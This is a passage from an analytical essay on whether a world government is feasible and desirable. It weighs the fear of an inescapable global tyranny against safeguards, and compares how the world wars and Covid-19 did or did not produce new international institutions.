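Koenig-Archibugi concludes only that global democracy is unlikely but not impossible. His test makes that conclusion easy to reach, because a single exception is enough to show that a supposed requirement is not necessary. The test removes several popular reasons for dismissing global democracy but does not help much in estimating its chances. In his 2024 book, he also rejects force as a route to a world state, since nine countries have nuclear weapons. A voluntary union would need favourable political conditions in many countries at the same time.

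### Fear of a tyranny with no outside

People who think a world authority could work might still oppose it because it could become a tyranny. If nobody could ever undo that tyranny, even a small chance of it may be enough to put them off.

Writing in the 1790s, Kant thought that reason required a world republic, but he settled for a voluntary federation without powers of coercion. He did so partly because states did not want to give up their independence and partly because he feared a worldwide despotism, even though no ruler at the time had the means to watch everyone.

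In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that new technology could make such a regime last. Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it. Soviet leaders attempted reform partly because they compared their country with richer and freer ones. As Bostrom also pointed out, a world government would have no foreign rivals or examples. It could also use surveillance to detect opponents, medicine to keep its rulers alive for longer, and genetic or personality tests to choose loyal successors. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admitted that these figures were guesswork, but they show that he thought the risk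 depended heavily on whether other independent countries survived.

The American legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries most that nobody could emigrate from a world state. Millions of people have escaped bad governments by emigrating. Somin thinks migration is in some ways a better form of political choice than voting, because one person's vote almost never decides an election, whereas a migrant's decision changes which government they live under. That also gives migrants a reason to find out what each government is like.

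Somin also points out that small risks add up. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and puts the risk over a century at 37 per cent. But 37 per cent is the chance that it would remain a democracy. The risk is 63 per cent, which strengthens his point. At 0.1 per cent a year, the risk would be about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

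A federal constitution could leave most decisions to national governments, but Somin doubts that such limits would hold, because the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often during crises. Koenig-Archibugi finds some reassurance in a statistical model, which he describes in Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*. He trained the model on the features of countries where democracy survived or broke down, then gave it the features of the whole world as if it were one country. The model predicted that a democratic world state would be about as likely to stay democratic as the average country that has been a democracy at some time since 1900.

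That average includes Germany before 1933 and many countries that later had military coups. More importantly, every country in the data had other countries around it. Foreign governments could support its democrats, shelter its exiles or defeat its dictator. The model cannot show how a democracy would fare without such outside help, which is the situation Caplan and Somin fear.

Wendt replies differently, arguing that a world tyranny would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. He adds that sovereign states already kill foreigners who have no means of holding them to account, which is a fair criticism of the present system. His claim about instability depends on whether oppressed people could still organise, and Caplan argues that surveillance might stop them.

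Limiting a global body's powers is a better safeguard than relying on its subjects to rebel. If the body only inspected laboratories and had no army, people could still move between countries and national governments could resist any overreach. Somin warns that even bodies like this may effectively grow into a world state. Hooghe and Marks's data cast some doubt on this, since organisations with a lot of pooled authority have usually had it from the start. The danger would be greater if the body needed to watch everyone, as in Bostrom's pandemic case. One precaution would be to have one institution inspect, another judge and states carry out any punishment.

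Somin accepts that the risk of tyranny might be worth taking if a world government were the only way to prevent something worse. He expects agreements among a few major powers to be enough, and gives greenhouse gas emissions as an example. His argument is much less convincing for a virus that a small group could make in any country.

### Whether catastrophe creates institutions

Some supporters of a global body expect a disaster to change governments' minds. Wendt notes that states tried to build collective security systems after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. He suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war might one day help unite the world. The Covid-19 pandemic is a more recent test of the same idea.

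| | First World War | Second World War | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Almost 10 million | More than 50 million | About 15 million in 2020 and 2021 |
| Who led the negotiations | The victors | The main Allied powers | No single group; nearly all countries took part |
| Result | A League that needed unanimity for most decisions | A Security Council with binding powers and a veto for five members | An agreement that gives WHO no power over national policy |
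| Speed | Covenant adopted within six months of the armistice | Charter signed before the war with Japan ended | Agreement adopted after five years, with an annex still unfinished |

The number of deaths does not explain these results, because the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 probably killed more people than the First World War, but governments created nothing like the League in response. Unlike the pandemics, the wars left a small group of victors who had already worked together and could write rules while their enemies were too weak to object. The victors also had plans ready, since American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials had agreed on most of the UN's structure in 1944. Covid-19 had no victors, and it left governments blaming each other.

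The pandemic did lead to more shared authority where strong institutions already existed. In July 2020 the leaders of the European Union agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together to help their economies recover, although several had long opposed common debt on that scale. Disaster may therefore strengthen an existing institution more easily than create a new one.

The history of 1945 is also less encouraging than it seems. Governments signed the UN Charter six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, so they designed the Security Council in response to conventional war. The following year they negotiated over the Baruch Plan in response to the atomic bomb, but failed to agree. Rousseau had raised another difficulty in the eighteenth century. He believed that only a revolution could unite Europe's states, and that it might immediately do more harm than the union would prevent for ages. Waiting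 for a nuclear war to produce an authority that could prevent nuclear war would carry the same risk in an extreme form.

Governments would have to learn about existential risks from a smaller disaster or a near miss. Such events have produced quick agreements when states had to give up little. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests above ground and under water. In 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, governments adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. Neither treaty gave an outside body the power to shut down a dangerous reactor.
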